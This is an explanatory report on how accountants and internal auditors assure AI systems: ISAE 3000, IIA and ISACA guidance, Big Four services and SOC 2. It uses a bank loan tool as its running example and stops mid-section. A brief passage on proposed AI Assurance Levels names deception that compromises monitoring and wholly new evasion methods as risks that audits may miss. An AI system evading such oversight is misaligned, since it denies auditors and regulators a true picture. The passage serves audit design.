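# How accountants and internal auditors provide assurance on AI

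## What limited and reasonable assurance mean, and how far they fit AI

AI assurance means testing an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses one, against stated benchmarks and reporting a conclusion that other people can rely on. Accountants in public practice and internal auditors both do this with methods they already used on company accounts and computer systems. The accountants work for outside firms that a company hires, and they report to people who cannot check for themselves, such as investors and regulators. Internal auditors work inside the organisation, examine its risks and controls, and report to its board. Their own professional standards also use the term "reasonable assurance". An outside practitioner may use internal auditors' work as evidence after checking their competence, objectivity and methods.

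The label "AI audit" covers many kinds of assessment, some from consultancies that may not follow accountants' standards. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarises a joint paper in which the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and its Canadian counterpart make this point. Accountants use a narrower definition, which comes from ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote the standard, and national bodies issue it to their members, as in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015).

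### The parts of an engagement

A bank might use an AI tool to screen personal loan applications. The tool estimates the risk of default from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, then approves the application, rejects it or passes it to staff. As a control, a loan officer reviews every rejection before the bank sends the letter. The bank's regulator and the investors who buy its loans want to know whether they can trust this arrangement.

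An assurance engagement needs at least three parties. Here the bank's management is the responsible party, an accounting firm is the practitioner, and the regulator and investors are the intended users. The bank may use the report too, but it cannot be the only user. The engagement also needs a subject matter (the thing being examined), criteria to judge it by, enough evidence, and a written report with a conclusion. If one of these is missing and the client cannot supply it, the practitioner must normally turn the engagement down.

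ISAE 3000 allows two arrangements. In a direct engagement, the practitioner measures the subject matter. In an attestation engagement, someone else, usually the client, measures it and the practitioner tests the result. Suppose that in an attestation engagement the bank publishes a statement that its tool wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants, and the practitioner confirms the figure. The statement is accurate, so the bank gets a clean report even though the tool performs poorly. The practitioner has to treat that performance as a failure in the conclusion only if the criteria include a limit, such as 1%.

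### Two levels of assurance

Practitioners work at one of two levels, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion they accept.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | The practitioner evaluates the design of relevant controls and confirms, by more than asking staff, that the bank has put them in place | The practitioner considers the process behind the information and often goes no deeper |
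| Evidence | The practitioner assesses the risks of material error and responds to them, testing whether controls work in practice when relying on them or when other tests cannot suffice | The practitioner looks where material errors are likely, examines fewer items, leans more on questions and trends, and digs further if something looks wrong |
| Risk that remains | Low, but never zero | Higher, and the report must tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower |
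| Conclusion | "In our opinion, the bank's stated error rate is correct in all material respects." | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the bank's stated error rate is materially wrong." |

Even reasonable assurance, the higher level, is not a guarantee, because practitioners test samples, controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance ranges from barely more than an inconsequential gain in confidence to just under reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports can reflect very different amounts of work. A limited assurance report therefore ordinarily describes the work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does.

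The threshold for a material error is the same in limited and reasonable assurance engagements, because it depends on what readers need. A limited engagement is only less likely to catch the error. A practitioner cannot make up for a vague claim about AI by offering less assurance on it, because under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable at one level are unsuitable at the other. A practitioner who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

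Several services resemble assurance without being assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the bank might ask a firm to rerun 200 applications from March and count the changed decisions. The firm reports "seven changed" and stops. It offers no conclusion, and readers must judge for themselves whether 200 was enough, whereas an assurance practitioner decides how much to test and has to test more when the results are surprising. In advisory work a firm recommends improvements for the client's own benefit. Certification ends in a certificate that an organisation conforms to a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems. An organisation can hold that certificate and still run a biased model, as Shea Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out. (Brown has a stake in the alternative: his firm, BABL AI, certifies algorithm auditors.)

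### Controls or error rates

The phrase "assurance on the loan tool" doesn't specify what the practitioner examined. EY's *AI assessments* (2025) distinguishes three types of assessment: governance assessments, which look at the structures around an AI system; performance assessments, which measure the system against set metrics; and checks of compliance with laws and standards. The first two correspond to a governance audit and outcome testing, and they produce very different reports for the bank.

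In a governance audit, the subject matter is the bank's controls as they operated from, say, January to June. The practitioner checks a sample of rejections for the loan officer's review, inspects the approvals for each change to the model, and reads the monitoring logs. The practitioner then concludes whether the controls operated effectively in those six months. In outcome testing, the subject matter is the tool's error rate. The practitioner feeds the tool applications for which the right answer is known and counts the mistakes, in total and by group.

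Either report can be clean when the other would show serious problems. Loan officers may sign off on every rejection within seconds, always agreeing with the tool, so the paperwork is in order but the tool's mistakes go uncorrected. Or the tool may perform well during the week it is tested, at a bank where nobody would notice if it later got worse.

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* uses a similar fictional lender as its example and pairs the two kinds of test. For fairness, the auditor reviews the lender's policies on training data and compares approval rates between demographic groups. For reliability, the auditor inspects error logs and reruns old applications to check that the scores match. The rerun tests only consistency, so a tool that made the same mistake twice would pass. The article therefore adds manual calculations for a sample of cases. Its advice on reporting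 is less sound, because it links substantive testing with reasonable assurance and reviews of controls or documents with limited assurance, a link that ISAE 3000 does not make. A practitioner can give reasonable assurance on controls, and often has to test controls in a reasonable assurance engagement.

### Criteria

Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. They are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results using them. A usable criterion would name a measure, a tolerance and a population, so "the tool is fair" does not qualify.

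The choice of fairness measure can determine whether an AI tool passes. Suppose there are 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 800 in the first and 600 in the second would repay. A perfect tool approves exactly those people. It makes no errors in either group, so it passes a test of equal error rates. But it approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other, so it fails a test of equal approval rates by 20 percentage points. An accountant has no professional basis for preferring one test to the other, because that choice is a matter of law or policy.

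Credit adds another difficulty because the bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it cannot count the rejections that were mistaken in that sense. The practitioner can instead measure, for example, whether the tool rejects people who meet the bank's written lending policy. That criterion is workable, but it does not test whether the policy itself is sound.

Published frameworks help only in part. Auditors can evaluate a system against ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, but these guide how an organisation develops and maintains AI and set no acceptable error rate for a loan tool. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart suggested that, where suitable criteria are lacking, the responsible party or whoever commissions the work could select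 them, which would let a bank choose the criteria for judging its own tool. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner has to consider who chose the criteria and how much room for bias they leave, and an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose them.

### Material errors and the size of the sample

An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's users. In financial statements, practitioners can often start from an amount of money. Suppose the loan tool wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants overall but 8% of those over 65. Investors might not care about this, but a regulator enforcing discrimination law would. The standard allows practitioners to weigh the number of people affected and any breach of law, so they could take the regulator's view, but it directs them to the common needs of users as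 a group. A wrongly rejected applicant may be seriously harmed by a single error but is probably not one of the intended users.

Even with a threshold in hand, the practitioner needs to know how many tests are enough. Suppose the tool receives n test applications that all meet the lending policy, and accepts every one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

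p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool passes all 60 tests, the bound is about 4.9%, so at this level of confidence the tool could still be rejecting nearly one in twenty qualified applicants. If 100,000 qualified people apply in a year, that is up to 4,900 wrong rejections. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 tests with no failures, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure among the 60 raises the bound to about 7.7%. The bound is also much higher for subgroups. If only ten of the 60 test applicants are over 65, ten passes leave a bound of about 26% for that age group.

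None of these percentages comes from ISAE 3000. Under the standard, the level of assurance is a matter of professional judgement and is not ordinarily suited to being quantified, so "reasonable assurance" does not mean 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand variations on one invented applicant are not 30,000 independent tests. Running a loan tool that many times costs little, but establishing the right answer for each case is expensive and may take an experienced underwriter.

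Brown lists sample size and materiality among the open questions for systems whose outputs vary from run to run. He also asks how practitioners should treat variation between demographic groups when that variation is what they are examining.

### Testing an opaque model through its controls

When a subject is too large or too complex to check item by item, auditors normally test the controls around it. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) recommends this for machine learning because tests of individual decisions may not show whether the system works correctly. *Building the architecture before the crash*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, argues that auditors can concentrate on the training objectives, evaluation criteria and other parts of an AI system rather than examine every output, just as they do not examine each of the millions of transactions a bank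 processes daily.

The comparison is only partly valid, because a credit score can't be checked independently the way a payment can. Anyone can recompute the right amount of a payment, and a control such as a daily reconciliation will expose a wrong one. To know whether the loan officers' review catches bad rejections, somebody has to measure how many it catches. Opacity hinders measurement less than it might seem to, because a practitioner who cannot explain a single decision can still count errors across thousands.

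ICAEW's example of checking a credit model for gender bias shows why a practitioner needs both kinds of test. The practitioner could resubmit applications with only the gender reversed and see whether decisions change, or review how the developers removed gender and proxies for it, such as first names, from the training data. If the model has no gender field, the first test will find no bias, even if the model has learned it from proxies. The second test depends on the developers having thought of every proxy. Comparing actual results for men and women would catch bias that both tests miss, provided the bank may lawfully hold data on applicants' gender.

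### How long a conclusion lasts

A practitioner's assurance conclusion on a process covers only the period of the engagement. It does not cover whether the process will keep working, and the practitioner has no duty to keep testing after the date of the report. This does little harm with accounts, since last year's revenue does not change. But a reader of a report on the loan tool wants to know how the tool will assess applicants next month.

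The bank may retrain the model, or its supplier may update it. Even if the model doesn't change, the old tests will no longer resemble real use if the bank starts using it for mortgages or a recession changes who applies. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart discuss a period of perhaps six months or a year, chosen by the responsible party. ICAEW doubts that a one-off engagement suits a model that keeps learning from live data, and it prefers a programme of occasional reviews.

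*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. It warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each conclusion should therefore state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and should lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance when those change. The bank could easily adopt this by tying the report to one version of the tool and one type of loan. However, there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new examination. If every small update voids the report, the bank will rarely have a valid one, but if only major releases do, the report will sometimes describe a version of the tool that is no longer in use.

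### The profession's reply

Accountants answer that these are problems of content and that their framework already fits. The IAASB described its draft of *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* as a principles-based standard for use on a broad range of subjects. The California Society of CPAs' *Assurance in Emerging Systems* (2026) calls the profession's rules on licensing, independence and quality control "plug-and-play", but says that criteria and methods for AI are still developing. Brown makes the fullest case, arguing that the profession already has detailed rules for independence, evidence, report structure and levels of assurance, and that people who reinvent them for AI will probably do it worse.

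Brown's best evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. He says the European Commission modelled the audits on ISAE 3000 and specified reasonable assurance. The audit firms could handle questions of procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But there were hardly any criteria for the algorithms' behaviour, so each firm developed its own from the text of the law. Brown reads this as a success for the framework, but it also means that two firms could have examined the same algorithm and reached different conclusions, which reliable criteria are meant to prevent.

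Sustainability reporting offers a precedent for filling the gap. ISAE 3000 was the framework for that work until the IAASB approved a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000 (FM magazine, *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*), which takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to The Accountant. By contrast, the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) contains no project for an AI assurance standard. Its entry for assurance on other specific subjects is still at the information-gathering stage, and its only example is the digital tagging of company reports. In the United States, the AICPA is consulting on changes to its own standards, partly with emerging areas of assurance in mind (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*).

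Assurance on AI lacks more than criteria. Brown himself says it also needs guidance on evidence and materiality for systems with variable outputs, and practitioners who understand both auditing and machine learning. Another opinion piece, Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, makes two complaints that better criteria would not resolve: present frameworks are voluntary, and examiners see only what the institution chooses to disclose.

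### A scale built for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in place of the accountants' two. The scale centers on access and the risk of deception. At each higher level, the auditor spends more time, gets more access and trusts the company less. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Work and access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
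|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through its programming interface | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
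| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the group thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. It expected level 2 to follow by mid-2026, and said the top two levels might be achievable in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

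Level 1 uses the accountants' term, and its sample conclusion, that auditors "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, has the same negative form, but the two scales measure different things. Under ISAE 3000, the parties first settle the subject and then choose how much assurance to seek on it. On the newer scale, the subject grows with the level, from one system to a whole company. A practitioner who ran the bank's tool on 30,000 well-chosen applications might give reasonable assurance on that one error rate but would remain near the bottom of the AI scale, because the test would show almost nothing about the rest of the bank.

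The two also call for different degrees of trust in the company. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must stay sceptical but may ordinarily accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them. The practitioner also asks management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. Auditors at level 4 would assume that a well-funded company might be trying to cheat them, and would check the records of its computing hardware for hidden training runs.

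## How internal auditors examine their own organisation's AI

The bank's internal auditors may examine its loan tool before any outside accountant sees it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets their profession's standards, which define the job as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service", as quoted by IIA-Australia (2026). The same team can therefore advise the bank on its AI and later audit it. The IIA's main guidance on this work is its Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework, which it first published in 2017 and has since rewritten.

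### The framework since 2017

Accounts differ on how many components the original framework had, because the IIA changed its own count. The first of three papers, the IIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, listed six, all set within the organisation's AI strategy:

- AI governance: who is accountable for AI, and whether they have the skills to oversee it
- data architecture and infrastructure: how the organisation stores, protects and gives access to its data
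- data quality: whether the data are complete, accurate and reliable
- measuring performance: whether AI helps to meet the organisation's objectives
- the human factor: human error and bias in the design and use of AI
- the black box factor: how far anyone can understand the algorithm

By the third paper, copyrighted 2018, the IIA had regrouped these into three components (AI strategy, governance and the human factor) and seven elements, with separate entries for cyber resilience, AI competencies and ethics.

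The third paper also gave examples of audit procedures, some of which measured what the AI did. To look for unintended bias, auditors would compare actual results with intended ones and check whether bias explained any gap. They would also borrow stress tests from banking to see how the AI performed in extreme conditions. In the paper's credit example, a model rates a borrower as low risk after years of punctual mortgage payments, but the borrower could afford them only because of tax benefits that are about to expire. A stress test that removed the tax benefits could reveal the coming defaults, even if the model's paperwork looked fine. But for the black box, the paper suggested only reviewing policies and asking the people responsible whether they could explain the algorithm.

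In an August 2023 brief, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, the IIA found the framework still largely relevant despite six years of advances in AI. The brief relied heavily on one audit director, Eric Wilson of Gulfport Energy, and stated that it was not formal guidance. Wilson described a problem that auditors following older habits would miss. His team at a former employer had written controls for each part of an automated system, then realised they also needed controls over the whole, including limits on how far the AI could modify the other parts.

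Four months later the IIA released a revised framework anyway, alongside the online library that it announced in *IIA Launches an AI Knowledge Center*. In September the IIA (2024) updated the framework again, expanding the coverage of generative AI and large language models and putting more weight on ethics and board oversight.

### The Three Lines Model

The current framework has three domains: governance, management and internal audit. They follow the IIA's Three Lines Model, which separates the people who run an activity from the people who check it. At the bank, the first line is the lending department, including the data scientists who run the tool and the loan officers who review its rejections. The second line is risk management and compliance, which monitor the lending department. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board, which oversees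 all three.

The IIA makes management responsible for testing AI. For each project, managers should decide how to validate the system before launch and whether to test it continuously afterwards, since its results will change with its input data. EY's *How internal audit can adapt to AI* likewise leaves model testing to other functions, though it also lists auditing AI performance among internal audit's own tasks. This division avoids duplicated work, but an internal auditor who never repeats any of the tests has to rely on results from the teams under audit.

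### The checklist, applied to the loan tool

The framework ends with a practitioner's checklist. Much of it covers what management should have in place, and the last part sets out the internal auditor's own steps. For the loan tool they would look roughly like this:

| Step | What the auditor does at the bank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make an inventory of AI uses | Meets lending, IT and data science staff, and records what the tool is for, who runs it and who supervises it | Interviews, documents |
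| Understand the input data | Asks who can change applicants' records and how the bank checks that they are complete; if a supplier hosts the data, obtains an outside auditor's report on its controls | Interviews, documents |
| Verify how the bank tests the AI for effectiveness and bias, before and after launch | Asks for the test plan, the results by applicant group and any results since launch | Documents about the tool's behaviour |
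| Verify objectives, leadership and policies | Reads the project's approval, its success measures and the bank's policy on acceptable AI use | Documents |
| Verify that risk management covers AI | Looks for the tool's ethical, legal and financial risks in the bank's risk assessment | Documents |
| Verify reporting to the board | Reads the board papers | Documents |

No step in the checklist requires the auditor to run the tool. The closest is verifying how the bank tests it, but an auditor who does only that learns just the error rate the developers reported. The IIA's goal is similarly indirect. It says auditors should mainly evaluate how the organisation keeps its input data accurate and understand how it examines the output. The checklist requires less direct testing than the 2018 procedures, which had auditors compare results and run stress tests themselves.

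The IIA calls the checklist a quick-start guide that auditors should adapt, so the bank's team can add measurements. It could have an experienced underwriter apply the lending policy to 300 of the tool's rejections. It could also test the loan officers by adding 50 invented applications to their queue, all wrongly rejected. If the officers overturn only ten, their review catches about 20% of the tool's mistakes, and probably no more than a third even allowing for the small sample. Internal auditors are well placed to run this test because they are at the bank all year and know how the queue works.

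Management should report to the board on the tool's success measures, bias and other unintended results, data losses and legal compliance. Internal audit should check that this reporting happens and add its own findings, including what it could not find out. If the tool's supplier refused to describe its training data, an auditor following the IIA's example would record the gap as a risk and update the board if biased results later suggested a problem with the data. The bank might then move to a supplier with better documentation. This process is orderly but slow. The bank could check for bias sooner by comparing approval rates between groups on the day the supplier refused.

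In 2026 the IIA added support tools for the framework, which IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) calls a recent addition. The four listed in the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* are questionnaires, so they too collect answers from people rather than measurements from systems. They cover management's risks and controls, its risk assessment, the board's oversight and internal audit's coverage of AI.

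### What "reasonable assurance" means to an internal auditor

The IIA says on its website that the framework "emphasizes reasonable assurance". In the framework, this means a high but not absolute probability that controls will mitigate the risks, and auditors should apply the same logic to AI. This is looser than reasonable assurance in ISAE 3000, the higher of that standard's two levels, though an investor might take them to be the same. The IIA's definition describes what good controls can achieve, not how much evidence an auditor needs before giving an opinion.

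Elsewhere in the framework, the IIA is much more cautious. In the Portuguese edition, it says that internal audit will probably be able to provide only limited assurance ("apenas avaliação limitada") because AI is complex and changes rapidly. Under ISAE 3000, the two statements would mean different levels of work. The IIA doesn't tie either of them to that scale, so it is safest to read them as general statements that controls can make failure unlikely and that an audit of AI can't establish everything.

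When a bank states in its annual report that internal audit has reviewed its AI loan tool, outsiders learn only that somebody outside the lending department looked at it. They don't learn the criteria, the sample size or the findings, because the auditors wrote their report for the board. A regulator with the power to demand the full report can read the tests and ask whether management fixed the problems. Investors get an assurance opinion written for them only if the bank also hires an outside practitioner, who may use the internal auditors' work.

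### ISACA's guidance

ISACA, an association of more than 195,000 technology professionals, comes closer to asking auditors to test how AI systems behave. Its IT Audit Framework (ITAF) covers how IT auditors plan, perform and report their work. Holders of its Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) qualification must follow the framework, according to ISACA's *ITAF Updates Reflect Evolving Emerging Technology Landscape*. ISACA published the fifth edition, the first since 2020, in February 2026. ISACA says the new edition adds guidance on auditing AI and machine learning, extends the scope to AI governance and continuous assurance, and comes with updated guidelines on designing, selecting and evaluating samples.

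In *Why ITAF 5 Matters*, Mary Carmichael, the edition's lead developer, writes that audit teams now have to assess how technology behaves in practice, "not just whether policies exist". She recommends running automated checks between audits, and analysing every transaction where a small sample would give little assurance. At the bank, an auditor would normally pick perhaps 60 rejections and look for the loan officer's sign-off. With the system's logs, the auditor could examine all 40,000 rejections from the past year and see how long each review took. If a typical review took four seconds, the auditor would know that loan officers were rubber-stamping rejections, which the 60 sign-offs might not reveal.

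Even with complete data, someone must judge whether each rejection followed the lending policy. Carmichael gives no error measure or pass mark for an AI system, so the auditor would have to find those in the law or the bank's own rules.

ISACA's AI audit toolkit is a library of controls for auditors to check, so it is more useful for planning a governance audit than for measuring an error rate. ISACA also launched a credential in 2025, Advanced in AI Audit, for people who already hold an audit qualification such as CISA. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques, but passing it does not show that someone has experience of testing a live credit model. The training in the IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* is more about using AI than auditing it, and includes a course on writing prompts and a certificate on using AI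 to coordinate assurance work.

### Whether internal auditors are ready

Fewer than 30% of 213 internal audit leaders in North America and Europe felt confident auditing AI-related risks, according to the 2025 survey behind Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026*. Optro commissioned the survey and sells audit software, so it benefits if audit teams feel unprepared. But in an earlier poll of over 1,200 people by the consultancy Protiviti and the IIA (CPA Practice Advisor, 2024), only 13% of respondents trusted their IT audit teams to evaluate AI risks (Accounting Today, *Internal auditors say AI risks are the toughest*). The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the higher figure in 2025 is not evidence that confidence has grown.

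Internal auditors have been much quicker to use AI than to feel able to audit it. Gartner (2026) polled 161 audit heads during a webinar in May 2026 and found that 93% of their teams used AI to some degree. Using a chatbot to draft reports does not teach a team how to test a credit model for bias.

It is harder to say how many teams audit AI. The best regular survey of audit plans is the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), which drew 373 responses in late 2025. On average, audit heads expected to devote 9% of their plans to cybersecurity and 8% to other IT. The survey has no separate category for AI, so an audit of the loan tool could fall under IT, compliance or operations.

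The same survey suggests that many teams would struggle to pay for the missing skills. The share of audit heads who called their funding insufficient rose from 22% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Financial firms with 5,000 employees or fewer had an average of 8.8 full-time internal auditors, including outsourced staff. A team of that size might manage to hire one data scientist. The IIA suggests bringing in outside specialists for the most technical work, such as deciphering algorithms.

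### Judging one's own employer

Even skilled auditors would still be employees. If they find that the loan tool discriminates, they have to report it to the organisation that pays their salaries and may have based its growth plans on the tool.

The profession addresses this by splitting the reporting line. The head of internal audit reports functionally to the board or its audit committee, which approves the audit plan and decides the head's evaluation and pay. An executive handles only day-to-day matters such as expenses and staffing procedures. In the Foundation's survey, 85% of audit heads reported functionally to a board or similar body, as did 95% of those in financial services. The survey also found that 89% of audit heads had attended every audit committee meeting in the past year.

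This protects auditors from a manager who wants to suppress a finding, but executives keep some influence. At listed companies outside finance, 78% of audit heads reported administratively to the chief financial officer. In financial services, 21% did, while 47% reported to the chief executive. Either executive may be counting on the loan tool to cut costs.

About 86% of audit heads were responsible for something besides internal audit, including risk management (34%) and regulatory compliance (27%). If the bank's audit head also runs risk management, the second and third lines have the same boss, and auditing how the bank monitors the loan tool means auditing that person's own department. The Foundation acknowledges that such duties may raise questions about independence and objectivity.

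Advisory work causes a similar problem. The IIA has held since 2017 that internal auditors should not own or be responsible for putting AI into operation, and in 2018 it said the same of AI performance measures. But it also wants them involved in AI projects from the start, and says organisations should consider including them in the AI leadership team, provided this does not compromise their independence. Audit teams spend about a quarter of their time on advice. An auditor who helped the lending department choose a fairness measure in March is poorly placed to call it the wrong measure in September, even if the auditor never formally owned the decision. This is the self-review threat, the risk that people won't fairly judge work that they or their colleagues did.

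A reporting line to the board also does not address the board's own interests. The directors may have approved the loan tool themselves, and they decide how the bank responds to an unwelcome finding and, unless the law requires disclosure, whether to tell anyone outside. In *The Pivotal Role of Internal Audit in Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief, the IIA argues that internal controls and governance help protect consumers from AI's hazards. They can do so if the board acts on what its auditors find, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected cannot know whether the auditors found the fault or what the directors did about it.

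## What accounting firms offer and what their AI reports cover

PwC, KPMG and EY all sell the kind of outside opinion the bank's investors would need. With Deloitte, they make up the Big Four, the accounting networks that audit most large listed companies. Their formal assurance mostly covers the controls around an AI system. They usually sell tests of how the system behaves as a separate service, often as advice to the client.

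### The firms' services

PwC (2025) announced Assurance for AI in the United States on 3 June 2025, calling it the first service of its kind. It includes an independent view of an AI system's robustness and fairness, reviews of governance and data, and comparisons with leading practice. PwC describes these as "independent assurance and other related services" without saying which are assurance, so a client cannot tell from the announcement whether a fairness review would produce an opinion for outsiders.

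The British launch seven weeks later was clearer. PwC UK (2025) offers formal assurance on "relevant AI controls", under standards from bodies such as the IAASB. It treats testing for accuracy, fairness and robustness as advisory work, which it had already sold for years. At the bank, PwC could give the regulator an opinion that loan officers reviewed rejections as the bank's policy requires. It could also measure how often the tool rejects qualified applicants over 65, but that result would go to the bank's managers, who could keep it private. PwC also offers reviews of controls as advisory work, so a client can have the same controls examined with or without a formal opinion.

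*KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) lists four services that KPMG announced in September 2025. One is formal assurance against set frameworks, including SOC reports (accountants' reports on a service provider's controls), FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services), the requirements of the bank messaging network SWIFT, and HITRUST (a security framework that began in health care). None of these frameworks sets an acceptable rate of wrong rejections for a loan tool. KPMG also validates models and tests them with statistical methods, but lists this work separately from formal assurance. The remaining service checks whether new AI systems affect a company's controls over financial reporting.

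EY has been updating its SOC reports for AI and developing attestation services that cover a system from development to retirement, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Richard Jackson, who leads EY's work on AI in assurance, told the magazine that auditors usually have to supplement the published frameworks, because some errors that are acceptable in a system that books holidays are unacceptable in one used in heart surgery.

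EY's 2025 paper with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) describes three types of assessment that help classify these services, though the types overlap. For instance, an assessment against ISO/IEC 42001 examines governance and also checks conformity with a standard.

| Service | Type of assessment | Formal assurance? | Standard or framework named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC UK: controls around AI | Governance | Yes | Standards from bodies such as the IAASB |
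| PwC UK: accuracy, fairness and robustness | Performance | No, advisory | None |
| PwC in the US: Assurance for AI | Governance and performance | Partly; PwC does not say which parts | None |
| KPMG: attestation | Mainly conformity | Yes | SOC, FedRAMP, SWIFT, HITRUST and others |
| KPMG: model validation and statistical tests | Performance | Listed separately from formal assurance | None |
| EY: SOC reports and attestation for AI | Mainly governance | Yes | SOC |

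Neither PwC nor KPMG said in these announcements whether its opinions would give reasonable or limited assurance, or whether anyone outside the client would see them.

### The case for accountants

CPA Canada and the AICPA published a joint paper in July 2025 arguing for the profession's role in building trust in AI. CPA Canada's press release for the paper, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), calls accountants "uniquely positioned" to close the trust gap and cites PwC as an example of a firm already doing this work.

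The argument, like Brown's, depends more on how accountants work than on what they know about AI. But their licences require them to have people with the relevant expertise on the team. The paper accepts that this may mean bringing in data scientists or AI engineers, as Accounting Today reports.

This case is strongest for controls. Accountants have tested access rights and approvals for software changes for decades, and a bank's controls over its loan tool look much the same. The data scientist would do most of the work of measuring an error rate, while the accountant would contribute a sample that the bank did not pick, a record of every test, and an opinion that the firm is accountable for.

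The paper also lists the parties whose cooperation an auditor may need, including the AI's developer, its suppliers and their own suppliers. If the bank bought its loan tool from a software company, an auditor hired by the bank can inspect the loan officers' reviews but may have no right to examine the software company's model. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects engagements on how AI functions to take place mostly at developers, and engagements on governance at the businesses that use it. If so, the software company's auditor might test the tool on typical borrowers, and nobody would test it on this bank's applicants, who may be older or poorer.

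Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, told the Journal of Accountancy that an AI vendor must first decide which risks it is trying to control, which helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". A vendor that worries about data theft but not age discrimination could get a thorough report with no mention of age.

### SOC 2 reports and their new criteria

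The bank would probably ask its supplier for a SOC 2 report before sending it any applicant's data. In it, a licensed US accountant gives reasonable assurance on the supplier's controls. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is required. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. SOC 2 reports go to customers and other informed readers. A supplier that wants a report it can publish can commission a shorter SOC 3 report.

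The bank could learn from a type 2 report that only authorised staff changed the model and that a manager approved each update. Processing integrity comes closest to covering the tool's behaviour, because it concerns whether processing is complete, valid and accurate. But the accountant judges this against the supplier's own objectives for the system. If the supplier designed the model to treat short credit histories as a bad sign, and the model does so, the report can be clean even though this disadvantages young applicants.

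Accountants can already cover AI in a SOC 2 report. Baker Tilly, another accounting firm, recommends fitting AI risks into the existing criteria, which draw on a widely used framework for internal control. Under the criteria for risk assessment, the supplier might identify the risk that the model will become less accurate in a recession. It would then design a control, such as comparing predicted and actual defaults each month. The accountant would check that staff made the comparison every month and followed up on any gap above a limit that the supplier chose itself.

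The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026) reported the start of the consultation in late October, and comments are open until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). Before the draft came out, KPMG expected it to streamline the criteria and cover emerging technologies such as AI.

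A second draft followed on 17 November. It covers how a supplier must describe its system in the report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). For AI, a good description could be as useful to the bank as new control criteria. If it named the model and version and explained which decisions the model makes, the bank could tell whether the report covered its loan tool. Under either draft, SOC 2 reports would still assess controls, not error rates.

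### SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification, which they billed as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). An AI agent is a system that can act by itself, for example by opening files or sending messages. Schellman, the accounting firm that was first accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, warns that an agent's mistake can cause further errors in connected systems.

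The two standards divide the work as follows:

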